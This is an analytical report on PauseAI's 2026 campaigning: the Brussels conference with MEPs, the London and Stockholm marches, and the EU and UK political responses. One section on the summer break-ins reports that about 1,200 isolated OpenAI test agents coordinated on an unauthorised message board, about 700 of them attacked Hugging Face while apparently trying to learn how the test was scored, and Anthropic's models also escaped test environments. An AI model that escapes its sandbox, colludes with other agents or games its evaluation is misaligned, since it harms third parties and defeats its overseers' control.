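- open negotiations for a global treaty to pause the development of frontier AI "beyond the current state of the art", conditional on demonstrable progress in safety research;
- set up international oversight, with monitoring of computing power, mandatory safety evaluations and enforceable red lines, before companies build larger systems;
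- champion democratic governance, so that a handful of companies and governments do not decide for everyone.

The Brussels demand was for a milder pause than the one in the group's treaty proposal, which would stop new systems at about the level of GPT-4. It would have stopped development at whatever companies had already built by February 2026. It also seemed to set a lower bar for lifting the pause, since "demonstrable progress" could mean much less than broad agreement that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. A company could claim to have made some progress already.

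The Parliament was the EU institution most likely to listen to PauseAI, but it could not grant the group's main request, which was to start international talks. Under the EU's treaties, the Commission recommends opening negotiations with other countries, and the member states' ministers, meeting in the Council, authorise them. The Parliament can pass resolutions urging the Commission to act, but the Commission may ignore them. Once an agreement is finished, the Parliament can generally only accept or reject it.

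In September 2024 the EU and the United States signed an earlier AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention, which commits countries to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use the technology. The convention does not limit what anyone may build, which probably made it much easier to sign.

### Why Europe should go first

PauseAI thinks no country can carry out a pause alone, and the United States had just ruled out joining one. At the New Delhi summit that month, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, had to explain to the MEPs why Europe should begin without the United States. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* gives his argument in some detail.

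Fournes started with the AI Act, which he called important but said "was not designed to address the existential risk" from a race to superintelligence. That is true of the original proposal, which was a kind of product-safety law. The later rules for general-purpose models partly address his concern. The Act's preamble mentions models that might copy themselves or train other models, and the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 lists loss of control among four risks that companies should assess. But the Act deals with one company and one model at a time, and nothing in it slows the race as a whole, so his main criticism is right.

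His next example was the Paris climate agreement of 2015, which he said countries had built "despite years of American resistance". This is misleading, because Barack Obama's government helped design the agreement. Obama and Xi Jinping announced their climate targets together in November 2014, and negotiators let countries choose their own targets partly so that Obama could join without a Senate vote. Fournes's description better fits the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States never ratified. It entered into force in 2005 anyway, but global emissions kept rising.

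The Paris agreement better supports another of his points, that "American administrations change" and the framework must be ready when they do. Donald Trump took the United States out in November 2020. No other country followed, and Joe Biden rejoined within four months. Trump has since withdrawn again, so the example also shows that an American commitment may not last beyond the next election.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that a climate agreement is useful even if some countries don't join, because every tonne of carbon dioxide a country doesn't emit helps a little. A partial pause may not help, since by PauseAI's own account a single developer anywhere could build the system that kills everyone. In that case, Europe would have given up the little frontier AI it has, and the danger would be about the same.

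Fournes also cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which he said had "reshaped global data practices without American participation". That is largely true. Since May 2018 the law has protected people in the EU wherever the company handling their data is based, and companies that break it can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. Many companies found it simpler to adopt one standard for all their customers, and lawmakers in Brazil and California passed similar rules.

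But the EU could do this because companies wanted to sell to Europeans. The EU can attach conditions to products used in Europe, much as the AI Act does, but a company can train a model in Texas and release it everywhere except Europe. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about the rules. To enforce a pause through its market, the EU would have to shut out any company that trained a forbidden model anywhere in the world. A company that believed it was close to superintelligence might well accept losing the European market. Complying with the GDPR cost companies money, but a pause would stop them from building what they are competing to build.

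Fournes's last argument, that chipmakers depend on ASML's machines and Zeiss's optics, avoids this difficulty because that dependence gives Europe leverage even over companies that never sell anything there. But the Dutch government controls the export permits, so MEPs can't use that leverage themselves.

Fournes concluded from his examples that when enough countries build a credible framework, it creates a "gravitational pull that even reluctant powers cannot ignore ...". The treaty banning nuclear weapons casts doubt on that rule. It has been in force since 2021 and dozens of countries have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons. Europe could still usefully draft a pause treaty, work out how inspectors would verify it and gather the first signatures, because all of that takes time and a crisis might suddenly make governments willing. Fournes's examples support this kind of preparation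 much more than they support the hope that a treaty would draw Washington in.

### Russell's warning to the MEPs

"We are on a trajectory towards a loss of control," Russell told the meeting. He said most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10% and 50% if companies built a superintelligence, and compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet. In the AI Impacts survey that PauseAI used in 2023, the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording, so "most experts" seems too strong unless Russell had a narrower group in mind. He also said that eight out of ten top researchers were convinced human-level AI would lead to a loss of control. PauseAI gives no source for either figure.

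The newsletter compares Russell's range with the probability of a nuclear meltdown, which it puts at one in ten million. Designers calculate roughly that probability for a year's operation of the newest reactors, but the actual rate has been much higher, with at least five meltdowns in about 20,000 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The newsletter therefore exaggerates the gap between the two risks, but the comparison still holds because society would never license a power station with a 5% chance of killing everybody.

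### What the politicians said

PauseAI's headline says that parliamentarians "acknowledge the catastrophic risks" of AI. The group quotes four of the eight who came.

| MEP | Party and role | Reported words on the danger | Reported words on a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ondřej Kolář | Czech, centre-right; host of the conference | "something terrible might happen" | Wants to "regulate the pace of development" |
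| Saskia Bricmont | Belgian, Green | A "wake-up call" is coming from the companies' own chief executives | Momentum is "gathering towards a moratorium" |
| Brando Benifei | Italian, social democrat; co-led the Parliament's work on the AI Act | Loss of control is a real threat | None, but "we need to deal with the risk" |
| Victor Negrescu | Romanian, social democrat; a vice-president of the Parliament | None | None, but "we do need a global approach" |

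Three of the four acknowledged a serious danger, but none of them clearly asked for a pause. Kolář came closest to PauseAI's view because he objected to the speed of AI development as well as to particular uses. He thanked Fournes for sharing his worries and called AI "a great servant but a terrible master". Regulating the pace could mean a halt, or only a few months of extra testing before each release. His support was also useful to PauseAI because he belongs to the European People's Party, the largest group in the Parliament, whose MEPs might dismiss a campaign that only the Greens supported.

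Bricmont used the word "moratorium" to describe where politics was heading, but she herself proposed working with the chief executives on a framework. PauseAI's leaders later said that she agreed with the group and told them she could not act without more public support. They use this as the main evidence for their strategy of organising voters so that sympathetic politicians have enough support to act. Their reading of her remark is sensible, but a friendly politician might say the same to any campaigner whose demand she does not intend to take up, and one conversation is not enough to establish which was the case.

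Benifei's position had shifted slightly since July 2023, when he put present problems ahead of "apocalyptic scenarios". In 2026 he was willing to discuss loss of control at an event about superintelligence. PauseAI also quotes him as saying that, according to the International Monetary Fund, AI will replace 60% of roles in advanced economies. Either Benifei misremembered the IMF's 2024 study or PauseAI misreported him, because the IMF found that about 60% of jobs in those economies were exposed to AI and expected roughly half of those to benefit from it.

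Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute also spoke about jobs, and Russell warned about autonomous weapons. A politician could therefore agree with much of what the speakers said without accepting that AI might cause human extinction.

Negrescu's remark that the EU "can still influence governance structures" only weakly supports Fournes's belief in European influence, because almost any MEP could have said it about almost any technology.

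### Benifei and the code of practice

Benifei offered the most specific idea of the day, and PauseAI has published two versions of it. In Miller's account, Benifei argued that the AI Act is more than a product regulation and that the code of practice can be extended to cover "internal deployment", meaning a company's own use of a model it built.

This matters because a company's own staff are usually the first to use its strongest model, and they may have it write software or run AI research for months before any customer sees it. The route to extinction that Barten and Meindertsma describe begins with an AI that improves AI. A law that applied to models only when they went on sale would apply too late to address this risk.

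The Act gives Benifei a decent case. Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The preamble exempts models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, but not models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the rules. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the code is voluntary and cannot add to the Act's duties. Benifei's extension would probably work for a company that sells a model in Europe and also uses it, or its close successor, internally, but a company that kept its best model entirely to itself could argue that the Act did not apply.

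*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, internal OpenAI agents went onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face. The danger came from systems in use inside a laboratory, the gap that Benifei had reportedly wanted to close.

PauseAI's leaders give a stronger version of his idea, saying the conference led him to suggest extending the code towards "conditional restrictions on development beyond capability thresholds". Under such a rule, if tests showed that a model could, for example, carry out AI research by itself, its makers would have to stop developing it until they had met certain safety conditions. Companies that sign the code already promise to continue developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable, but they decide for themselves what counts as acceptable. If regulators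 set the threshold instead, the EU would have a small-scale pause, for one model at one company, but the rule would not bind a rival that stayed out of the European market.

Covering internal use would mostly add checks, while a threshold could stop work altogether. Benifei may have proposed both, but it is impossible to know how firmly without a recording, and PauseAI's newsletter from that week doesn't mention either proposal. Miller hopes the group can work with Benifei on the changes.

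### What the Parliament did afterwards

Miller says several participants have since met their own MEPs to follow up, but names no MEP and reports no result. PauseAI's leaders say people who met at PauseCon founded a Belgian chapter within weeks, which gave the movement year-round volunteers near the EU institutions.

The Parliament's next large decision on AI was to postpone part of the AI Act. The European Parliament's *The Week Ahead* (2026) listed a committee vote on 18 March on the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that delays the duties for high-risk systems. The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *European Parliament Adopts Position on Digital Omnibus AI Act Amendments* (2026). An MEP could consistently support both giving employers more time to check their recruitment software and a treaty on superintelligence. Still, Fournes had asked lawmakers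 to go further than the Act, and a month later most of their work on AI was about delaying parts of it.

Benifei was also working on the omnibus. The programme of the *“Fight for Us, Not for Them” Summit* (2026), published by the digital-rights network EDRi, lists him as giving a short talk on democracy and the Digital Omnibus on 23 June. No later call by Kolář, Bricmont or Negrescu for a pause has been found.

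The political mood changed in September. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Franzen reports that Amodei feared a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He asked the whole industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to the first of three steps. Four days later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, borrowed his phrase when she told MEPs that she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026).

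That was a striking statement for a Commission president, and PauseAI had first asked the EU for something like it in May 2023. But von der Leyen offered to support what companies were already doing, which resembles Bricmont's suggestion in February much more than Fournes's treaty. The timing also suggests that Amodei and the attack on Hugging Face prompted her statement, rather than a conference seven months earlier. Others doubted that the EU could do much, and the next day Euronews published an article titled *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

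On 22 October, MEPs in Strasbourg debated the global governance of AI, a subject closer to PauseAI's own. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports broad support for working with other countries, including the United States and China, and says several speakers compared the risks to those of nuclear weapons. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who had helped steer the Digital Omnibus through the Parliament, said of China that "we have to start talking to people that we don't agree with".

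The Commission's answer was more modest. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, pointed to the many existing forums, such as the G7 and the UN, and said the EU wanted to advance joint work on evaluating models and on verification. In February, PauseAI had asked for safety evaluations and monitoring, and any pause treaty would need ways to verify compliance. But Síkela did not present this work as preparation for a pause. MEPs still disagreed in the debate about how strictly to regulate AI within the EU. Soares reports that the Commission also defended withdrawing a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, which some lawmakers wanted to revive.

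On 12 November the Parliament passed a resolution that included a request for an international agreement, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions. The agreement would cover technologies that matter for global security, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The resolution is mainly about how the EU's own institutions use AI, and says that machines should not replace human political responsibility. For PauseAI it was still a better result than anything its four quoted MEPs had promised in February, because the Parliament had now voted for an international agreement of some kind. The Commission does not have to act on the resolution, and there is no sign so far that it has asked the member states for permission to negotiate a pause.

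## London, February 2026: a joint march with campaigners against AI's present harms

On Saturday 28 February 2026, five days after the demonstration in Brussels, PauseAI's British chapter marched through the King's Cross area of London. It organised the march with Pull the Plug, a months-old group that campaigns on AI's present harms, and several smaller groups. About 300 people marched, according to the better estimates, though published figures range from 100 to "thousands". PauseAI called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI, which is plausible but hard to confirm because nobody keeps a register of such protests.

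The marchers gathered at noon outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road and stopped for speeches at Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. They ended at a church in Bloomsbury, where Pull the Plug's sign-up page, *March Against The Machines*, had advertised free food and a discussion. PauseAI had said that the organisers were in touch with the police and wanted a family-friendly event. The march still held up traffic on a main road. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026), a mocking column in The Spectator, describes an ambulance stuck behind it for a few minutes.

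Pull the Plug called the event the March Against the Machines. PauseAI used that name on one version of its event page and "AI Safety March" on another. Chants ranged from "It's not too late to regulate" to "If they build Big AI, every one of us will die".

### What the two groups wanted

PauseAI asked the heads of the AI companies to support "a pause in principle" by publicly promising to pause if every other developer did so at the same time and independent auditors checked each company and country. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already told the journalist Emily Chang that he would support such a pause. PauseAI counted this as a first success and wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to follow.

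Like PauseAI's similar request at Bletchley Park, this one would be very easy for a chief executive to agree to. It could still be useful, because companies would find it harder to blame their rivals for the race if they had all promised to stop together. But Hassabis's statement had not visibly slowed Google down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down that September, but the attack on Hugging Face is more likely than the march to have prompted him.

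Pull the Plug addressed the British government. According to Transformer, Frieda Lurken, who had earlier helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, founded it at the end of 2025. On its website, Pull the Plug said it was pulling the plug on "a handful of AI billionaires", not on AI. It complained about lost jobs, the copying of artists' work without permission or payment, teenagers who confide in chatbots, and discrimination by AI systems in government and the courts. It also mentioned experts' fear that AI might go "rogue" after becoming part of essential infrastructure, so it did not dismiss PauseAI's main concern.

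It demanded that the government fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. As Extinction Rebellion's *Citizens' Assemblies* explains, organisers choose the members at random, like a jury, to represent the whole country. The members spend several weekends learning about the subject and discussing it before making recommendations. Extinction Rebellion has long campaigned for such assemblies on climate change, and Lurken probably brought the idea with her.

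Making the decisions binding is the difficult part. In 2017 an Irish assembly recommended ending the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion, but the ban ended only after parliament called a referendum and voters approved the change the following year. Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a French climate assembly's proposals "without a filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. A British government could promise to carry out an assembly's decisions, but it could not force Parliament to pass the necessary laws.

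The two demands could also conflict. PauseAI wants a pause, while Pull the Plug wants randomly chosen citizens to decide, and those citizens might listen to the experts and vote to keep building. If they voted for a pause, their decision would not bind companies in California or China. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) later proposed combining the two ideas through an assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. That would address the problem of borders, but governments would still have to comply with the assembly's decisions.

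The organisers did not need to settle any of this in February. The coalition's statement to the government included both the binding assemblies and the global pause, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

### The older quarrel

Campaigners against AI's present harms and campaigners against extinction risk had often treated each other as rivals. The first camp, usually called AI ethics, grew out of research on systems already in use. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The second camp, AI safety, grew out of arguments, such as those in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, about machines that did not exist yet.

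Ethics campaigners raised objections PauseAI had heard since 2023, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and flatters AI companies. Safety campaigners reply that society can correct a biased hiring system but not extinction, and that governments can deal with both problems.

This disagreement is partly about how likely a catastrophe is, which a joint march cannot settle, and partly about whether the two camps compete for public attention. If the public will give AI only a fixed amount of attention, each camp gains at the other's expense. But the camps can help each other if anger about stolen artwork makes people more willing to listen to warnings about superintelligence. Lurken took the second view, telling Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that campaigners did not have to play them off against each other.

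Joseph Miller expected some resistance from others in AI safety. In a note of 4 February, he wrote that most people in the field favour broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings when actual partners don't emphasise existential risk. He had found Pull the Plug's organisers "very sincere and good to work with".

### What the marchers were worried about

Marchers often brought up creative work. A picture-book author or illustrator told Transformer that AI was "scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". She had spent six hours making a flag with the words "AI is the thief of everything". A friend of hers was more worried about a future in which nobody would need to make art. A musician called Andy suggested licensing legitimate uses of AI instead of banning it.

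Extinction Rebellion's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer who also works in a creative job, describes a lawyer who saw the march passing and joined it. He used AI every day to draft documents and said, "It writes better than me sometimes." He was worried about his own job.

Many people mentioned data centres and the water they use. The environmental charity Global Action Plan supported the march and coordinated protests against data centres around Britain that weekend. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* reports a speech by Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, who said that developers of about 140 planned data centres had requested 50 gigawatts of power, while the whole country's demand had peaked at 45 gigawatts on the coldest day that February. The comparison is somewhat misleading, because developers may never build many of these centres, and those they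 do build will not all run at full power.

Weapons got less attention than one might expect, given that Anthropic was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models and OpenAI had just replaced it as a supplier for classified systems. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, spoke about the dispute and the danger of autonomous weapons, but the marchers Transformer asked had not been following the story. This suggests that the organisers had reached people who do not usually read AI news. The organisers may also have missed an opportunity, since Transformer cites research by Social Change Lab in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

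A few marchers did share PauseAI's main worry. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but was alarmed by how fast they were improving. He feared being turned into a paperclip, a reference to Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up everything, including people.

### What each side gained and risked

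The joint march gave PauseAI a larger crowd and made its demand for a slowdown look less like the concern of a single group, but PauseAI risked losing its message. The Extinction Rebellion article, for example, says that the marchers "were asking for a pause" but never mentions human extinction. It describes the pause as time for people to decide together what to build. PauseAI would welcome that, but such a pause could end with a public vote, without any proof that AI is safe.

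*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, by a first-time protester who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, makes the complaint more bluntly. The marcher liked Maxime Fournes's speech but thought most of the others were poor, and felt that generic hostility to big technology companies overshadowed the references to extinction. Rachael Kent, a digital-economy lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI. The marcher still felt positive about PauseAI but would probably skip another protest organised jointly with a group they disliked.

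Pull the Plug gained an experienced partner with volunteers in London, but it risked being associated with predictions that people considered absurd. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, the blogger sayyesdono described hearing "doomer" rhetoric and a lot of hype about how transformative AI would be, and called this "the worst possible popular front". To the blogger, it seemed far from the places where people encounter AI. The blogger was also unhappy to see PauseAI presented as an equal partner, but thought the mixed crowd had potential.

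One marcher complained of hearing too little about extinction, and another of hearing too much. The speakers covered both extinction and present harms, and each critic probably noticed the part they disliked. The opposing complaints suggest that neither group had taken over the march, but also that the coalition might lose committed people from both.

Assemble, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, ran the assembly in the church, where the two camps had a chance to talk to each other. People sat at about a dozen tables and discussed what worried them about AI and what to do about it, then one person from each table reported to the room. At the first-time protester's table, three people were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. The speaker from another table said everyone could agree on letting people hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp. Extinction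 came first in the long list in the final summary.

This was a friendly way to end a protest, but it was not the kind of citizens' assembly that Pull the Plug demands. The participants had all chosen to join a march against AI companies, so their conclusions are weak evidence of what a random sample of the public would decide.

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller says the chapter will keep its focus on human-level and superhuman AI rather than merge its message with its partners'. This is because he considers the risks from such systems the most severe and thinks a movement about future AI can grow faster than one about existing harms. He also thinks the group's name makes its demand hard to water down, because it appears on every banner.

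### How many people marched?

The published figures differ by a factor of at least 20.

| Who gave the figure | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | 100 | The opening rally |
| MIT Technology Review | A couple of hundred | The march |
| Real Media | Around a couple of hundred | The march |
| PauseAI, press release | More than 300 | The march |
| Transformer | 300 | Peak attendance |
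| Pull the Plug, quoted by Transformer | 500 | The whole day, including the assembly |
| PauseAI, website index | Around 500 | The march |
| Extinction Rebellion | Thousands | The march |

Some of these figures are compatible because they describe different things. Evans saw 100 people before the march set off, and others could have arrived late or joined on the way. Peak attendance is also bound to be lower than the total number who took part during the day.

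The gap between 200 and 300 is about what one would expect when people estimate a crowd by eye. The first-time protester also guessed 300, but was only 80% confident that the true number was between 200 and 500. Few of the other estimates included a margin of error, though they were probably just as uncertain.

Pull the Plug's figure of 500 is harder to accept. If attendance peaked at 300, another 200 people must have taken part at other times. The assembly can explain only some of them, because Real Media saw "dozens" of people there and most had presumably marched. Well over 100 people would have had to leave early or join late during an event of about four hours, which is possible on busy streets but a lot of turnover for a small march.

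PauseAI has published conflicting figures for the march. Its press release says that more than 300 people marched, while the website's one-line summary of that release says around 500. Whoever wrote the summary may have used Pull the Plug's total for the day without explaining it. Other sites then repeated the larger number. Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) starts with "up to 500 protesters" but ends with "five hundred people marching through London". It compares this with the handful who protested outside Microsoft in 2023, which makes the movement's growth look even faster than it was.

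"Thousands" is wrong on any definition. Two thousand people walking five abreast, with 1.5 metres between rows, would form a column 600 metres long, and no other witness describes anything close to that length. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer recalls walking near the front, where it is hard to see how far back a march goes.

The best available estimate is a peak of about 300 marchers, which could easily be off by 100. Nobody seems to have published a direct count, and no police figure has turned up. One person with a clicker can count a march of this size as it passes a lamp post, and a second person can check the result. Huge standing crowds are harder to measure because counters have to multiply the area by an estimated density, and a small error in density can change the total by thousands.

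PauseAI's share of the crowd is even less clear. Miller says the two main groups were there "in equal numbers", which would mean up to 150 people each. Another participant, relying partly on online sign-ups, guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's three to one. In that case PauseAI would have brought about 75 people, not many more than the 60 or so at its Google DeepMind protest the previous June. Either way, Miller's claim in the press release that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last" was not true, since only about 20 people had come to Parliament Square in February 2025.

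### Coverage, and silence from the companies

Miller lists reports in MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal. That is good coverage for a march of a few hundred people, particularly when the press was also covering the Pentagon dispute and the American attack on Iran.

The coverage varied widely in tone. Transformer was friendly but noted that the crowd was tiny compared with those at other recent London protests. Real Media was sympathetic and wrote mostly about corporate power, energy and the military. Evans compared the marchers to cavemen howling at an eclipse. His main argument was that experts in the 1970s had expected the silicon chip to leave almost everyone in Britain idle by 1999. This is a reasonable point against confident predictions of mass unemployment, but it has little bearing on whether companies could control a superintelligence.

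The march took place on a Saturday, when the companies' offices were closed. This suited people with jobs, but the marchers' audience at the offices was mostly security guards. Evans writes that six guards formed a line across Meta's entrance and others outside Google DeepMind told people to move back. No company seems to have answered the demand for a pause in principle, and no minister seems to have replied to either group.

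Pull the Plug had threatened to set up its own citizens' assembly if the government preferred to listen to lobbyists. By December 2026, its *Let People Control AI* was inviting people to discuss the results of "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI". The discussion was to follow a second March Against the Machines, which Pull the Plug organised on 5 December (Murden, 2026, *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*). There is no sign that the government has agreed to carry out the assembly's conclusions.

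## Autumn 2026: larger marches in London and Stockholm

About 1,000 people marched through London with PauseAI on 21 November 2026, more than three times as many as in February. Two weeks later, several hundred people demonstrated in Stockholm. PauseAI was asking for much the same thing as in 2023, but since the summer, AI agents had broken into companies' computers, and a senior researcher at Anthropic had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

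| Date | Action | Main demand | Published size | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | WeMove Europe's online petition | The EU should lead work on a temporary pause | None found | None found |
| 15 September | PauseAI UK at Downing Street | Stop companies developing the next generation of AI | None found | A senior minister, speaking elsewhere, said the government should "heed the warnings" |
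| 14 November | Pause IA and Stop The AI Race, march announced for Paris | The United States and China should end the AI race | No report that it took place | None found |
| 21 November | PauseAI UK, from the BBC to Downing Street | A treaty to halt training of the most advanced models | About 1,000 | None found |
| 5 December | PauseAI's Swedish chapter in Stockholm | Sweden's new government should do more to control AI | Several hundred, or "up to 800" | None found |
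| 5 December | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, from the BBC to Downing Street | Regulation and democratic oversight of AI | Hundreds | None found |

### The break-ins of the summer

In July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

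Anthropic had a similar problem. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the two companies announced about a week apart that their models had escaped test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, but neither paused the development of new models.

The break-ins are good evidence that a company can lose track of what its agents are doing, but weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, because cheating on a test is a long way from overpowering humanity. PauseAI could reply that Barten and Meindertsma had expected a disaster to begin roughly this way, with a system that does damage while pursuing an unrelated goal.

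### Who gave the 10% figure

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His best-known claim was that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

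The 10% figure came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Coxon gave no percentage. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) reports that Hubinger replied to Coxon, agreed that researchers at the company really believed this, and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He considered the risk from current models low but worried about a later superintelligence, for which he said Anthropic did not yet have an alignment plan.

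Some journalists combined the two warnings. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, wrote of a 10% chance of human extinction "by the end of the decade", which is Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) correctly credited Hubinger and gave his longer period.

The difference is fairly large because Hubinger's decade runs until 2036. If the risk were exactly 10% and spread evenly over those ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%. He may not think the risk is spread evenly, but nobody can get "10% by 2030" from his estimate without knowing how he would divide it.

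Hubinger knows the technology well, but his figure is still a guess, like the ones PauseAI had used in 2023. Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe is easier to check, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Outsiders can't verify his further claim that some executives are much more frightened in private than they admit.

Sceptics again suspected a marketing stunt, which Coxon denied. A stunt would have been strange, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public and Coxon was resigning because he thought both were irresponsible. The American senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, publicity that most companies would not want.

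### A petition and a protest at Downing Street

The idea of a pause had spread beyond PauseAI before Coxon resigned. In August WeMove Europe, which runs online campaigns on many subjects, started a petition called "AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!" The title resembled Pull the Plug's messaging, but the petition called for the EU to lead work on a temporary pause, which is close to what PauseAI had requested in Brussels in February. This was milder than PauseAI's request because PauseAI wanted an open-ended pause.

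There is no known reply to the petition from the European Commission. The closest is Ursula von der Leyen's September offer to support companies' own efforts to slow down, but there is no sign that the petition influenced her.

Soon after Coxon's posts, Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI UK volunteer, helped organise an emergency protest calling for the government to act. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Rehman as an astrophysics student who once hoped to find a way to extend human life, but has put her degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause extinction within two years.

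The group demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street probably on Tuesday 15 September, a week after the posts. IBTimes UK dates the protest to the Wednesday, but it used a stock photograph, whereas Foot published pictures of the protesters and quoted what Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said there. Neither article gives the size of the crowd.

Foot reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in the preceding days, a number that presumably came from PauseAI. Signing up takes a minute and carries no obligation, but this was still a huge change for Miller's chapter, which that spring could count on perhaps 100 people to come to events.

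"Suddenly the message clicks," Miller told Foot. He considered a 10% risk of extinction "somewhat optimistic" if development continues, but expected people to realise the danger and stop. He also argued that a pause would be easier than dealing with climate change, because campaigners were only asking companies not to build the next generation of AI, rather than asking people to stop using energy. This is a reasonable point about the public, who could keep the chatbots they already have, but it is less convincing about the companies, whose investors are paying for the next generation.

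The government's response was friendlier than the one ministers had given PauseAI in Westminster Hall the previous December. On the day of the protest Louise Haigh, deputy to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Trades Union Congress in Brighton that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of AI. She spoke of "huge risks" without the right guard-rails and said Britain was ready to work with other countries. However, she was not speaking to the protesters at Downing Street, and she did not offer a pause.

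### The march of 21 November

PauseAI UK returned to Downing Street on Saturday 21 November, this time with a march from near the BBC's headquarters. One of the fullest accounts, *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, puts the turnout at about 1,000 and says most marchers were young, but does not say who counted them. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives the same figure and adds that PauseAI called the event its largest rally to date, so the figure may be the organisers' own.

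The marchers wanted an international treaty that would temporarily stop companies from training the most advanced models and set binding rules for their development. One marcher said that models were getting out of control and called for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, comparing it to the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. PauseAI has used the same example for years, so some of its arguments were evidently reaching the marchers.

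Britain also still had no AI law of its own, as a House of Commons Library briefing had noted on 14 October, according to CiudadCCS. Existing regulators were covering AI within their own sectors. The industry's growth gives the government an obvious reason to hesitate. According to the government's own study, AI-related jobs in Britain grew by 51% in 2025, to 130,400, and the sector took in £33.6 billion. More than half of the country's AI companies have their registered headquarters in London. A pause on frontier models would spare many of these businesses, since most presumably use AI rather than build the largest systems, but ministers may not want to take the risk.

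Burnham does not seem to have replied to the marchers.

### Stockholm, 5 December

PauseAI's Swedish chapter gathered on Medborgarplatsen, a square in central Stockholm, at noon on Saturday 5 December and planned to march through the city. Its slogan was "Kontrollera AI – innan det är för sent!", meaning "Control AI before it's too late!"

*Hundratals demonstrerade för en AI-paus* (Johansson, 2026) reports up to 800 demonstrators in Stockholm, who demanded that Sweden's new government do more to control AI development. Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026) gives the figure as several hundred, which it took from the news service Omni. Techkoll is a weak source, since an AI writes its articles and a human editor checks them, but the two figures are compatible. "Up to 800" is a ceiling, so the crowd may have been much smaller. Nobody appears to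 have published a police count.

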